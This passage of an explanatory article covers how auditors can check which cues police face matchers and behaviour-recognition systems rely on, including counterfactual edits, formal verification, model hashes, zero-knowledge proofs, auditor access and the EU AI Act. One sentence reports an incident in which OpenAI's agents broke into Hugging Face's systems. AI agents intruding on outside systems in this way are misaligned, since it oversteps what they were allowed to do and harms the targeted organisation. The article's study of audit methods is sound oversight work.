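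The average hides large differences between backgrounds. When Zhou and colleagues tested CLIP with all 400 actions as possible labels, it labelled 89% of the people pasted into a weather studio as "presenting weather forecast". Backgrounds from ballet videos never caused this kind of error. An audit of a police system should therefore use backgrounds from the cameras the police use. The auditor could paste the same scuffle and the same hug in front of a nightclub, a station and a school. Pasting leaves visible edges, so the auditor should also paste people onto different backgrounds of the same kind as the original, as a control for the editing itself.

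A fixed camera shows nearly the same background all day, so the background can't explain why the system flags one person there and not another. But it could make the system flag more people at one camera than at another. For example, if most fights in the training videos took place outside bars, the system might need less evidence of a fight to raise an alert outside a bar.

Removing the background altogether makes a classifier less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues trained one only on cut-out people, its background errors fell from 23.4% to 2.1%, but its accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. Combining cut-outs with the full video preserved accuracy but reduced background errors by less than four percentage points.

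### Does skin tone change the label?

In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) ran a counterfactual test of skin tone in video. They used simulation software to animate artificial people performing 20 actions, with ten clips of each. They rendered each clip with seven different skin textures, keeping the movement, clothes, camera and background the same. They tested five public models and dropped two whose accuracy on the simulated clips was close to guessing.

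All three remaining models changed some of their answers when only the figure's skin colour changed. In one example, a model labelled the same movement "cartwheeling" when the figure was light-skinned and "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the figure was dark-skinned. TC-CLIP, the most accurate of the three, changed its answers most often.

The researchers then checked whether some pairs of skin tones produced more changes than others. Seven textures make 21 pairs, so they used a stricter threshold for significance, and nearly all the differences stopped being significant. They conclude that the models showed no significant bias between specific pairs. This finding is narrow, because a model equally sensitive to every change of skin tone would also pass the test. The models did use the skin texture in those clips, since nothing else had changed.

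It is less clear how much this matters, because a model undecided between two labels may switch after any small change in the pixels. Changing the shirt's colour by a similar amount would show whether skin colour has a special effect. The actions were also everyday ones such as jogging and drinking, while the police are more interested in whether a model labels a darker-skinned person's shove as a punch. An auditor could use the same software to animate shoves, hugs and falls, and to vary the person's sex, clothes or use of a walking stick.

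Counting real alerts by group can't replace such a test, because groups differ in how often cameras film them. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows mathematically that unequal exposure alone produces unequal false alerts, and that a threshold can magnify a small difference. Suppose a system flags anyone who has five innocent coincidences in a month, and these occur at random. Someone who averages one a month has a 0.4% chance of being flagged. Someone who passes twice as many cameras and averages two has a 5.3% chance, about 14 times as high, although the system treats both the same way.

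### When unusual means suspicious

A video anomaly detector has no list of forbidden actions. Developers train it on ordinary footage from a site, often by having it predict the next frame from the previous ones. It then raises an alert when the real frame differs too much from the prediction:

anomaly score = average over all pixels of (actual value − predicted value)²

Anything rare in the training footage can raise the score, whether or not it is dangerous. Suppose 100,000 people cross a square, 20 of them in wheelchairs, and the system flags the 100 most unusual. If wheelchairs were rare enough in the training footage, all 20 wheelchair users could be flagged. They would then make up 20% of the alerts but only 0.02% of the passers-by.

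The same person could set off an alert in one square and not in another, because each detector has learned what is usual at its own site. An auditor therefore has to test each site's version. The most informative evidence is the training footage, or at least a count of who and what appears in it. An auditor with access to the training process could add ordinary footage of wheelchair users, retrain the detector and see whether the alerts stop. If they did, that would show that rarity was the cause, though not which part of the image raised the score.

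### What time does to a heatmap

The networks in the basketball study processed 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels at once, 64 times as many pixels as the usual face crop. Importance is spread across these frames, so if an auditor covers a jersey in one frame, the score may hardly change because the other 15 still show it. Covering the jersey in every frame solves this but also hides how the torso moves, so the auditor can't tell whether the colour or the movement mattered. Recolouring the jersey in every frame would change only the colour.

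Lei and colleagues' heatmaps suggest a difference between the networks. For colour video, the marked areas stayed on the jersey and face throughout the throw, while for silhouettes they moved from the back and legs to the arms as the player released the ball. The researchers treat the maps as support for their other tests, not as proof.

A heatmap of the behaviour model also fails to show errors from earlier stages, when software detects each person and follows them from frame to frame. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars on four collections of street images. In 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection, children and adults were missed at significantly different rates. On night-time images, seven of the eight detectors missed women more often than men. If a surveillance system has similar faults, its behaviour model never receives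 some of the people it is supposed to judge.

Tracking errors can also cause false alerts. When two people cross paths, the software may swap their identities, so the behaviour model receives a track in which one person appears to lunge sideways. To check for this, an auditor needs the boxes and tracks the system stored at the time of the alert. The auditor can then correct them by hand and rerun the behaviour model to see whether the tracking caused the alert.

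### Stick figures in Mannheim and Hamburg

Developers can limit the cues a behaviour model uses by discarding most of the picture before the model processes it. Police in Mannheim and Hamburg use software that lays a stick figure over each person's limbs and estimates the behaviour from the figure's movements, as the German news site netzpolitik.org explains in *Eine reale Gefahr*. In Mannheim, the software checks for punches, kicks, shoves and defensive postures, and in Hamburg it also flags people who are lying down.

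If the behaviour model receives only joint positions, skin colour, faces, fabrics and the background can influence an alert only by changing those positions. This makes part of the audit easier, because the auditor can render the same movement with different skin or clothes and compare the joint positions that the pose estimator finds. If the positions are identical, the alerts will be too. If a long skirt hides the knees and the estimator puts them in the wrong place, clothing can still affect the alert.

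Reducing people to stick figures does not make them anonymous. In the basketball study, a network identified 94% of players from skeletons even when they wore different jerseys. Passers-by would be harder to identify, because the researchers had about 38 clips of each player and took the skeletons from professional broadcasts. Other networks did worse with skeletons, and VideoMAEV2 identified only 25% even with familiar jerseys. Still, limb proportions and habits of movement clearly can identify people. Fabian de Hair, a criminologist who studied the Hamburg trial, told netzpolitik.org in *Die Polizei wird zum Datenlieferanten* that nobody can yet check the claim that the method is especially good for privacy.

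Movement can also be a proxy. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, warns in *KI-gestützte Videoüberwachung* that such systems may more often flag anyone who is different, for example because they move jerkily or irregularly, which could include people with some disabilities. An alert for lying down will catch people who sleep on the street, even if the software works as intended. These are predictions, not measurements. Mannheim's police have tested their system for eight years without publishing results, according to *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah*, so outsiders can't compare alerts by sex, disability or dress. An auditor with access to the behaviour model could take the skeleton of somebody walking normally, add a limp or a crutch, and count the alerts.

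The training videos may have introduced cues of their own. Netzpolitik.org reports in *Für die Überwachungs-KI gibt es nie genug Gewalt* that Mannheim police officers have staged about 2,000 fights to train the software and expect to need 8,000 more. In the only public clip, the officers move sluggishly and hold back their punches. If officers play nearly all the fighters, the software could partly learn how police officers pretend to fight.

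Berlin's police switched on a similar system at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square, on 28 October 2026. Its developers trained it largely on AI-generated videos. If most of the violent examples were generated and most of the peaceful ones were real, the system could have learned to treat any oddity in generated movement as a sign of violence. Real fights would lack that oddity, so the system might miss them. The auditor could test for this by running the system on generated videos of peaceful scenes and counting the false alerts.

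The Berlin software also keeps learning from the movements of the people it films whenever an operator confirms or rejects an alert, according to digital-magazin.de's *Verhaltensscanner Berlin*. If operators more readily confirm alerts about people who stagger, the software could come to treat staggering as a sign of violence, and an audit done before the launch would not detect this.

*Interpretable Action Recognition on Hard to Classify Actions* (Anichenko, Guerin and Gilbert, 2024) describes a model that receives only rectangles around hands and objects, plus estimates of their distance from the camera. A person can inspect the measurements it uses, such as whether an object moves with the hand. Its precision (the share of its answers for each action that were right) averaged 0.51 across three similar actions, compared with 0.77 for VideoMAE, an ordinary video network. A police force that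 wants a system it can inspect may have to accept more errors.

### When the operator's words choose the cue

Some search tools let an operator type a description of what to look for. A system built on a model like CLIP turns the description into one template and each image into another, then ranks the images by their similarity to the description. The operator specifies the cue with a query such as "red jacket", but with "suspicious man", the cues depend on what the model learned from the captions in its training data.

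Even precise instructions give only partial control over which cues a model uses. Xiao and colleagues' re-identification model takes a short text instruction that the clothes are "changed" or "unchanged". Using "unchanged" for people who had changed clothes lowered rank-1 accuracy on PRCC from 67.0% to 61.4%, so the word influences which cues the model uses. But with the word "changed", the model still found 86.1% of people on LTCC in the same clothes and only 52.0% in different ones. Part of that gap may come from other differences between the images, but the instruction evidently didn't make the model ignore clothes.

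Zhou and colleagues found the same with a vision-language model, GPT-4o mini. Telling it to consider only the person and ignore the background reduced its background errors by 4.75 percentage points, and the best of 20 prompts that another model wrote reduced them by 9.85 points. An operator who searches for "people playing baseball" may therefore still get people who are just standing on a baseball field.

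The log of these searches records the operator's part in choosing the cue. An auditor can read it for queries that name ethnicity or religion, and for vague ones that leave the cue unspecified. If the log also records the software version, the cameras searched and the ranked results, the auditor can repeat a search with one word changed. Suppose a search for "man loitering" returns twice as many Black men as a search for "man waiting" in the same footage. The change of word caused the difference, but the network might be responding to skin tone, clothes or the street corner where the men stood. To find out which, the auditor can edit each of these in the footage and rerun the logged query.

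## Can it be proved that a network ignores a cue?

A counterfactual test compares a photograph with a few altered copies. If a face matches with its original skin tone and with a darker one, it might still fail to match at some shade in between. Formal verification closes this gap by proving that a decision stays the same for every input in a defined set, including the infinitely many that nobody tries. For a photograph x, a set S(x) of altered versions and a network's decision f, the statement to prove is

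f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

A program called a verifier searches for the proof and normally needs white-box access to do so. It either returns a proof or a counterexample (an altered picture that changes the decision), or gives up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement of this kind. A counterexample is as useful to an auditor as a proof, because anyone with access to the system can rerun it.

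### Writing "ignores skin tone" as a set of pictures

Before using a verifier, the auditor has to define S(x) exactly. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) explains why this is easy for some changes and hard for others. Brightening a picture adds the same number to every pixel, so the pixel values rise in a straight line. Rotating it moves the pixels, so their values change irregularly with the angle. Verifiers usually handle rotation by enclosing the rotated pictures in a larger, simpler set, which can make a true statement impossible to prove.

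No formula describes every realistic change of hairstyle or skin tone. An auditor could define a crude approximation, such as darkening every skin pixel by up to 20%, but a proof would cover only that recolouring and not the way real skin reflects light.

A generator offers a more realistic definition. In Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, the aim is to give the same classification to "all people differing only in skin tone". The researchers turn a photograph into a generator's list of numbers, z, and find a direction, a, that makes the skin paler. The set then consists of the faces generated from

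z + t × a, for every t between −ε and ε

where ε is the largest change allowed. This is precise enough for a proof, but it replaces "skin tone" with whatever the generator changes along that direction.

### Bounds on a toy network

Suppose a tiny network receives a brightness value x and computes

score = ReLU(x) − 0.5 × ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Let x = 2 + d, where the brightness shift d can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, so x lies between 1.5 and 2.5.

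The simplest verifier calculates a lowest and highest value for each part:

- ReLU(x) lies between 1.5 and 2.5.
- 0.5 × ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0.25 and 0.75.
- The score therefore lies between 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 and 2.5 − 0.25 = 2.25.

The score's true range is narrower. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers, so the score equals x − 0.5(x − 1) = 0.5x + 0.5, which runs from 1.25 to 1.75. With a threshold of 1.0, the system always reports a match, but the interval bounds can't prove it because their lower limit is 0.75. That limit combines x = 1.5 in one term with x = 2.5 in the other, and no picture has both values.

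A successful proof would show only that brightness can't change this decision within this range. It wouldn't show that the network ignores brightness, since the score still varies by 0.5. To prove that the network barely uses brightness, the auditor would need tight limits on the score itself.

Tracking how each part depends on x can tighten the bounds. CROWN, which many leading verifiers build on, does this by bounding each part with straight-line formulas. In the example, it would find 0.5x + 0.5 and prove the decision. If the input range included the point where a ReLU switches from 0 to positive, CROWN would have to enclose the bend between two straight lines, which could loosen the bounds again.

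Another way is to split the range of x into smaller pieces. With two halves, the interval method gives a lower limit of 1.0, which doesn't exceed the threshold. With four pieces it gives 1.125, which proves the match. But splitting takes far more computation when many values can vary. Halving the range of each of the 37,632 colour values in a face crop would give 2³⁷⁶³² pieces. Verification methods therefore use carefully chosen splits, often dividing the problem by whether particular ReLUs are on or off. Szász and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

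### What verifiers could prove by 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The table gives results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, on some of the image tasks.

| Network | Change to the picture | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
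| VGG-16, 138 million weights | one pixel to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, 64 × 64 photographs | small pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small transformers, 32 × 32 photographs | up to 1/255 per pixel value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Small object detector, 52 × 52 pictures | small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classifier of indoor objects, 32 × 56 pictures | camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Digit classifier joined to a generator | slanting the digit | 64 | 8 | 0 |

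VGG-16 has more weights than most face matchers, so the number of weights alone no longer rules out a proof. A bigger obstacle is the size of the input change that a proof covers. A change of 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary image file, while a visible change of skin tone shifts many pixels by dozens of steps. In the indoor task, the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

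Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks lose accuracy. One design in the competition classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly when trained for changes of up to 2/255, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it classified 66.0% of all the test photographs correctly and would still do so after any such change. When the same design was trained for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

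Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers penalised the fourth-placed tool for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner for one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. But it had ten penalties on other tasks, and the transformer task leaves out most of the cases that would expose a false proof. An auditor should run at least two verifiers, or ask for a proof that separate software can check.

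### Proofs about faces

Yuan and colleagues used generators to verify networks against changes such as opening or closing the eyes. They tested face recognition on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Verifiers in 2023 could not handle pictures of 256 by 256. The usual face crop is 112 by 112, which has about three times as many values as 64 by 64.

Peychev and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which works with larger networks. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each version and takes the most common answer. If that answer is more common than the others by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that no sufficiently small change to the input can alter it.

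Their networks judged whether a person was smiling. With ordinary training, the researchers could certify for only 0.6% of test faces that skin tone made no difference to the judgment. After they trained a network to give similar representations to faces that differed only along the skin-tone direction, the figure rose to 98.0%, while accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.9%. The improvement is large, but it was achieved with a new network and on a much easier task than telling people apart.

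Failure to certify a face doesn't prove that the network used skin tone, so ordinary networks may have ignored it on some of the other 99.4% of faces. The definition of skin tone also made a large difference. When the researchers calculated the skin-tone direction in another way, they could certify 34.0% of faces for networks with ordinary training. The original direction was the difference between the average pale face and the average face without pale skin, so it may have included differences in makeup or hair colour. The two definitions may also have allowed changes of different sizes.

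*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) bounds the probability that an attribute detector's answer stays the same as an unrelated attribute changes. In one example, the probability was between 0.83522 and 0.83528. A regulator may find such a figure more useful than a failed attempt to prove that the answer never changes.

The work closest to a police system is *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested ArcFace and two versions of FaceNet on generated faces, varying pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses within limits meant to preserve identity. They searched for changes that made the networks pick the wrong person out of 100,000. For ArcFace, the search found no such change for 84.9% of 5,000 faces, and the network was most sensitive to eyeglasses.

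They then tried to certify 500 faces with smoothing. If a share p of the noisy versions gives the right person and a share q gives the runner-up, the guaranteed distance is

(σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Shares of 99% and 1% give a distance of 2.33σ, but 60% and 40% give only 0.25σ.

Pérez and colleagues could certify only a "remarkably low" share of faces within the limits meant to preserve identity. They conclude that stronger attacks would fool the networks. They may be right, but the failed proofs don't establish it, and the guarantees apply to the smoothed networks, not the originals. They also acknowledge that their attribute directions remain partly entangled, so adding glasses may change something else as well.

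A proof for a deployed matcher would have to cover more than any of these. The matcher compares two photographs, and a cue they share can change both templates at once. Detection and alignment happen before the network receives the face, so a proof about the network alone misses their effects. Most importantly, each proof covers only one photograph or pair. Even a thousand successful proofs would not guarantee the result for the next passer-by, so nobody can yet prove that a face matcher ignores skin tone in general.

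### Explanations with a guarantee

A verifier can also check which parts of a picture are enough to determine a decision. *VeriX* (2022) goes through the pixels one at a time and checks whether any change, up to a set size, to the current pixel and those already left out of the explanation could alter the decision. If no such change could, it leaves the current pixel out too; otherwise, the pixel stays in. If the verifier is sound, no allowed change to the left-out pixels can alter the decision. If it is also complete, none of the pixels in the explanation could be left out as well.

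This is a stronger claim than a heatmap supports, but it doesn't mean that the network ignores the released pixels. For example, if either eye is enough for a match, the method releases whichever eye it starts with and keeps the other. The guarantee also covers only changes within the chosen size limit, which may be far too small to replace one hairstyle with another.

Each pixel requires a separate check, so a crop of 112 by 112 pixels would take about 35 hours at ten seconds per check. An auditor could instead test about 30 larger regions, but the explanation would be coarser. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents a later version that produces smaller explanations in less time.

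### Removing an attribute leaves its proxies

Developers can guarantee that a network ignores some information by never supplying it. If software converts every photograph to greyscale before the network receives it, two colours that become the same grey can't produce different scores. But a greyscale photograph still shows how light a person's skin is.

Removing an attribute from the templates has a similar limit, whether a developer deletes part of each template or trains the network to leave the attribute out. Suppose a developer removed every trace of sex except hairstyle from the templates in the imaginary town where 80% of women and 20% of men wear braids. If the town had equal numbers of women and men, guessing "woman" for everyone with braids would still be right 80% of the time. If the network still relied on braids, the gap in false matches between women and men would also remain.

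Whether decisions are independent of sex also depends on who is filmed, since the gap in decisions between men and women would vanish if both wore braids equally often. A proof about the weights alone therefore can't establish independence. An auditor also needs to know how cues vary among the people the police film and search for.

Removing every proxy isn't realistic for face matching. Jaw shape varies with sex, but it also helps tell people apart. A developer who removed every feature that varies with sex would probably make the matcher much less accurate.

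### Is the deployed model the tested one?

Any proof or test result applies to a specific version of the software. Yet people sometimes rely on results for another version, as Jennings did when he cited NIST's figures for an earlier Corsight algorithm. Version numbers help prevent this, but a vendor could change a file without changing its number.

A file fingerprint, or hash, is more reliable. A standard program turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a modern hash. The tester records the hash of the tested file, and an inspector later calculates the hash of the file on the police server and checks that the two match. The inspector shouldn't rely on a hash that the vendor reports.

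The hashes should also cover the software that detects and aligns faces. The threshold and watchlist can change from one deployment to the next, so the system should log them with each search. A matching hash shows only that the right file is on the server, not that it produced a particular alert. The inspector can check that by rerunning the logged image with the tested file and comparing the scores.

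The scores may differ slightly because computers round numbers. For example, Szász and colleagues note that 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0 or 1 depending on the order of the steps. They also built networks that behaved differently in particular computing environments, and none of the verifiers they tested detected the difference. An inspector should therefore rerun the image on the hardware and software that the police use.

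### Checking a secret model

A vendor may refuse to give anyone the file containing the network's weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes an alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The vendor first publishes a commitment, which hides the weights but prevents the vendor from swapping them later. When the system produces a score, the vendor also produces a proof that the committed weights, applied to this image, give this score. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment. Checking a proof usually takes much less computation than making one.

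*ZKTorch* (2025) can produce such proofs for many kinds of network. Tests on standard models, including the image classifier ResNet-50, used a server with 4 terabytes of memory. A police van would carry far less, so a data centre would have to produce the proofs later.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) combines zero-knowledge proofs with formal verification to prove that a secret network's decision withstands small changes to a picture. For networks with 2.9 million weights that read handwritten digits, each proof took about four to six minutes to make on one processor core and 10 to 14 seconds to check. For the fastest of these networks, making the proof took about 500 times as long as running CROWN alone, which needed 0.44 seconds. These timings leave out the step that fully hides the weights, which the researchers expect to add only modest overhead. Computing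 time grows with the cube of the number of neurons per layer, so doubling a network's width makes it about eight times as long.

Other systems protect the person instead of the vendor. *Bionetta* (2025) lets people prove that their face is close enough to a reference without revealing the face, but the network's weights must be public. *BioZero* (2024) describes an earlier system that proves the final step of a match, the comparison of cosine similarity with a public threshold. Police could use such a proof to show that they applied the threshold recorded in their log, but it wouldn't show which network made the templates.

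A police force wouldn't need a proof for every face. Essex Police, for example, could have made proofs for their 173 alerts and a random sample of the other comparisons. An inspector who can open the vendor's file can get much the same assurance by checking its hash and rerunning the comparisons, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

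## What may oversight bodies demand to see?

An inspector can check the hash of a vendor's file only if a law, contract or court order gives them access to the server. Researchers ran most of the tests described so far on public networks such as ArcFace, whose weights anyone can download. Police mostly buy systems whose vendors keep the weights secret, so what an auditor can learn about these systems depends largely on what the vendor and the police must hand over.

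### What each kind of access makes possible

| What the auditor gets | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Documents: test reports, software version, threshold, instructions to officers | Checking whether published error rates apply to the system in use |
| Decision logs: alerts, images, watchlists, outcomes, search terms | Counting alerts and known false alerts by group; finding the images behind a disputed match |
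| Match scores for images the auditor submits | Error rates at any threshold; counterfactual tests and sham edits; heatmaps made by covering parts of a face; frequency tests |
| Templates | Attribute classifiers; sparse autoencoders; adding a feature to two strangers' templates or removing it |
| Weights | Gradient heatmaps; scrambling checks; formal proofs; checking that the deployed file is the tested one |
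| Training data | Counting who and what is rare; looking for cues that accompany a label; retraining on changed data, if the auditor also has the training software |

An auditor with the model's weights can compute the template of any photograph and the score of any pair of photographs, but won't know which watchlist the police used or what officers did after an alert.

The man whom British police wrongfully arrested in January 2026 could find out whether his beard affected the match without seeing the model's weights. He would need only the two photographs, the match threshold and someone able to run edited copies of the photographs through the system. Only the police and the vendor can provide these, but doing so wouldn't reveal how the vendor built its network.

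### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors with only this access have to guess which ones will reveal a problem. They also can't examine the system's components separately. A developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have the model's weights and "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

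The most serious problem with auditing cues without access to the model's weights is that the auditor must guess which cues to test. But once an auditor suspects that the model uses beards, seeing the weights adds little to a counterfactual test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits on similar grounds, because their results reflect how the system would behave in practice. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit but does not settle when an auditor needs more.

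Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much deeper access to a model helps an auditor. They trained 1,650 small classifiers that treated two groups differently by varying amounts, then trained other networks to act as auditors and estimate the difference. They varied the number of queries, the size of the auditor's network and how many of the classifier's layers it could inspect. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the classifier's layers.

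In another of their experiments, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had submitted. Access to the internal layers was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped most, presumably because they retain the most information about the model's actual input.

The classifiers in the first experiment had only five input values, so the exact trade-offs won't carry over to a face matcher, but the general pattern probably will. A regulator that wants to compare false alerts between groups mainly needs more volunteers, perhaps 1,300 per group. If it suspects the vendor has shown it a different system from the one on the police server, more volunteers won't help, and it needs the file.

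### Secrets, security and cost

Vendors' main objection is that access exposes trade secrets. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making AI companies more secretive about their data and model designs, which leaves outside researchers relying on black-box methods. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google did have a narrow point about source code, because almost everything a face network has learned is in its weights rather than in the code that runs it.

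Security is a better reason for caution. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) supports deep access for auditors but warns that it could lead to leaks, theft or sabotage. Someone who stole a face recognition model's weights could use them to design a disguise that defeats the system. Stolen face templates would reveal personal attributes of everyone on the watchlist.

Cost is a weaker objection, because even sparse autoencoders need little computing power. Volunteers, labelled photographs and skilled staff cost much more, but a black-box audit needs them too.

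Secure inspection on the vendor's premises can meet most of these concerns. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that lets auditors run any computation on a model but not copy its weights. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes clean rooms with no outside network and no way to export data, where each auditor sees only what their task requires. An inspector could bring test photographs into such a room, draw gradient heatmaps, train attribute classifiers and leave with only the results.

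The terms of an inspection matter as much as where it takes place. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An inspector of a police system would need the right to choose the tests, run the deployed version and publish the findings.

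### What applies under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules on this kind of access. It classes several uses of biometrics as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, which covers searching faces in a crowd. The heaviest duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* recounts, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted one. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that provisions the amendments don't address keep their original dates. The resulting timetable is:

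| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring race, beliefs and other listed traits from biometric data | 2 February 2025 |
| Permission to process sensitive data to detect bias | 27 July 2026 |
| Authorities' access to data and source code; right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, but with little practical effect yet |
| Documentation, logging, human oversight and the two-person check | 2 December 2027 |
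| The same duties for systems already on the market that public authorities use | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

The access powers and the right to an explanation have little effect yet because they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A transitional rule also exempts operators of older systems from nearly all of the Act, with the ban as the main exception, until the design changes significantly or, for public authorities, until August 2030. A police force that buys a system in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before most of these duties apply. Retraining a network can change every cue it uses, but it is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

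### A ban on inferring traits, not on recording them

The ban covers systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to work out their race, sexual orientation or sex life, their politics, their religion or philosophy, or whether they belong to a trade union. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a system's purpose is central to whether it is banned. The Commission gives the example of a banned system that infers sexual orientation from photographs to target advertisements. A face matcher isn't banned merely because its templates record ethnicity, since its purpose is to identify people.

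Sex, age and disability aren't on the list. According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban also doesn't cover sorting people by skin colour, even though skin colour is an obvious proxy for race. The guidelines exempt labelling lawfully acquired biometric data sets, so an auditor can probably still label test photographs by ethnicity to compare error rates.

The permission to process sensitive data for bias testing, added in July 2026, is of limited use to outsiders. It covers vendors and the organisations that use their systems, and only if other data, including artificial data, wouldn't be adequate. They may not let other parties access the sensitive data, so a vendor can't use this permission to send photographs labelled by ethnicity to an independent auditor. The auditor would need another legal basis, or would have to ask the vendor to run the tests.

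### Documents, logs and the two-person check

From December 2027, vendors of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation that describes the system's general logic, its main design choices and its accuracy for specific groups. A general description of a face network could be accurate without mentioning any of the cues it uses, because the developers didn't choose those cues.

The Act's minimum log for remote biometric identification covers when the system ran, which database it searched, the input images that led to a match and who verified the result. The list doesn't include the similarity score, the threshold or the software version, although an inspector needs all three to check a rerun of a disputed match. It also leaves out images that produced no match, so the log alone can't show how often the system flagged people from each group.

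Vendors must also monitor their systems after sale, but this duty does not cover police forces' sensitive operational data (Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER IX*). A vendor may therefore never find out which of its alerts were false.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, and override it. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent and trained people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum uses, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

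Where the check does apply, a second reviewer adds little if both reviewers rely on the same cue as the network, such as hair.

### What European authorities may inspect

Under *Article 74* of the EU AI Act, data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, supervise biometric systems used by police and border agencies. Vendors must give these authorities full access, remotely if appropriate, to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data. The authorities can obtain source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements, and only after tests based on the vendor's data and documents have proved insufficient. Those requirements don't apply until December 2027, so an authority would struggle to show before then that it needs the code.

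The article doesn't mention weights, which an auditor needs for gradient heatmaps and formal proofs. An authority might obtain them as part of the source code, or under the EU's general product safety rules, which allow unannounced inspections and the reverse-engineering of samples. But a vendor could dispute either route.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documents too. Under the 2026 amendments, these requests go through the supervising authority, which must obtain the documents from the vendor or the police if necessary. If the documents don't settle whether someone's rights were infringed, *Article 77* lets the rights body ask the supervising authority to organise technical testing. This looks like the Act's most promising route to a counterfactual test, because the testing can address a specific suspicion and the rights body takes part.

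### Must anybody name the cues behind a match?

No provision of the AI Act requires a vendor or a police force to name the cues that led to a particular match. The closest is the right to an explanation in Article 86. It applies when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

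An arrest would probably qualify. The police could reply that the software suggested the person because their score was above the threshold, and that an officer compared the photographs and agreed. That would explain the system's role but not whether the score came from the person's nose or hair. A court might decide that the main elements include the cues, but the wording doesn't require this. National law can also restrict the right.

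AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. The GDPR may offer more than Article 86. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a woman's request for an explanation of an automated credit assessment. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A counterfactual test gives this kind of answer. But the ruling concerned fully automated decisions, and police investigations mostly come under a separate directive, so it is little help to someone arrested after an officer reviewed a match.

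### What a defendant can obtain

Criminal courts can order disclosure whether or not a regulator has acted. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey robbery case, the New York Police Department had run a surveillance image through face recognition and named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him out of photographs. His lawyers asked for details of the software and its error rates, the original and edited search images, the other candidates and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused, but a New Jersey appeal court reversed the decision, holding that the defence needed this material to test the technology's reliability and to challenge the witnesses' identifications.

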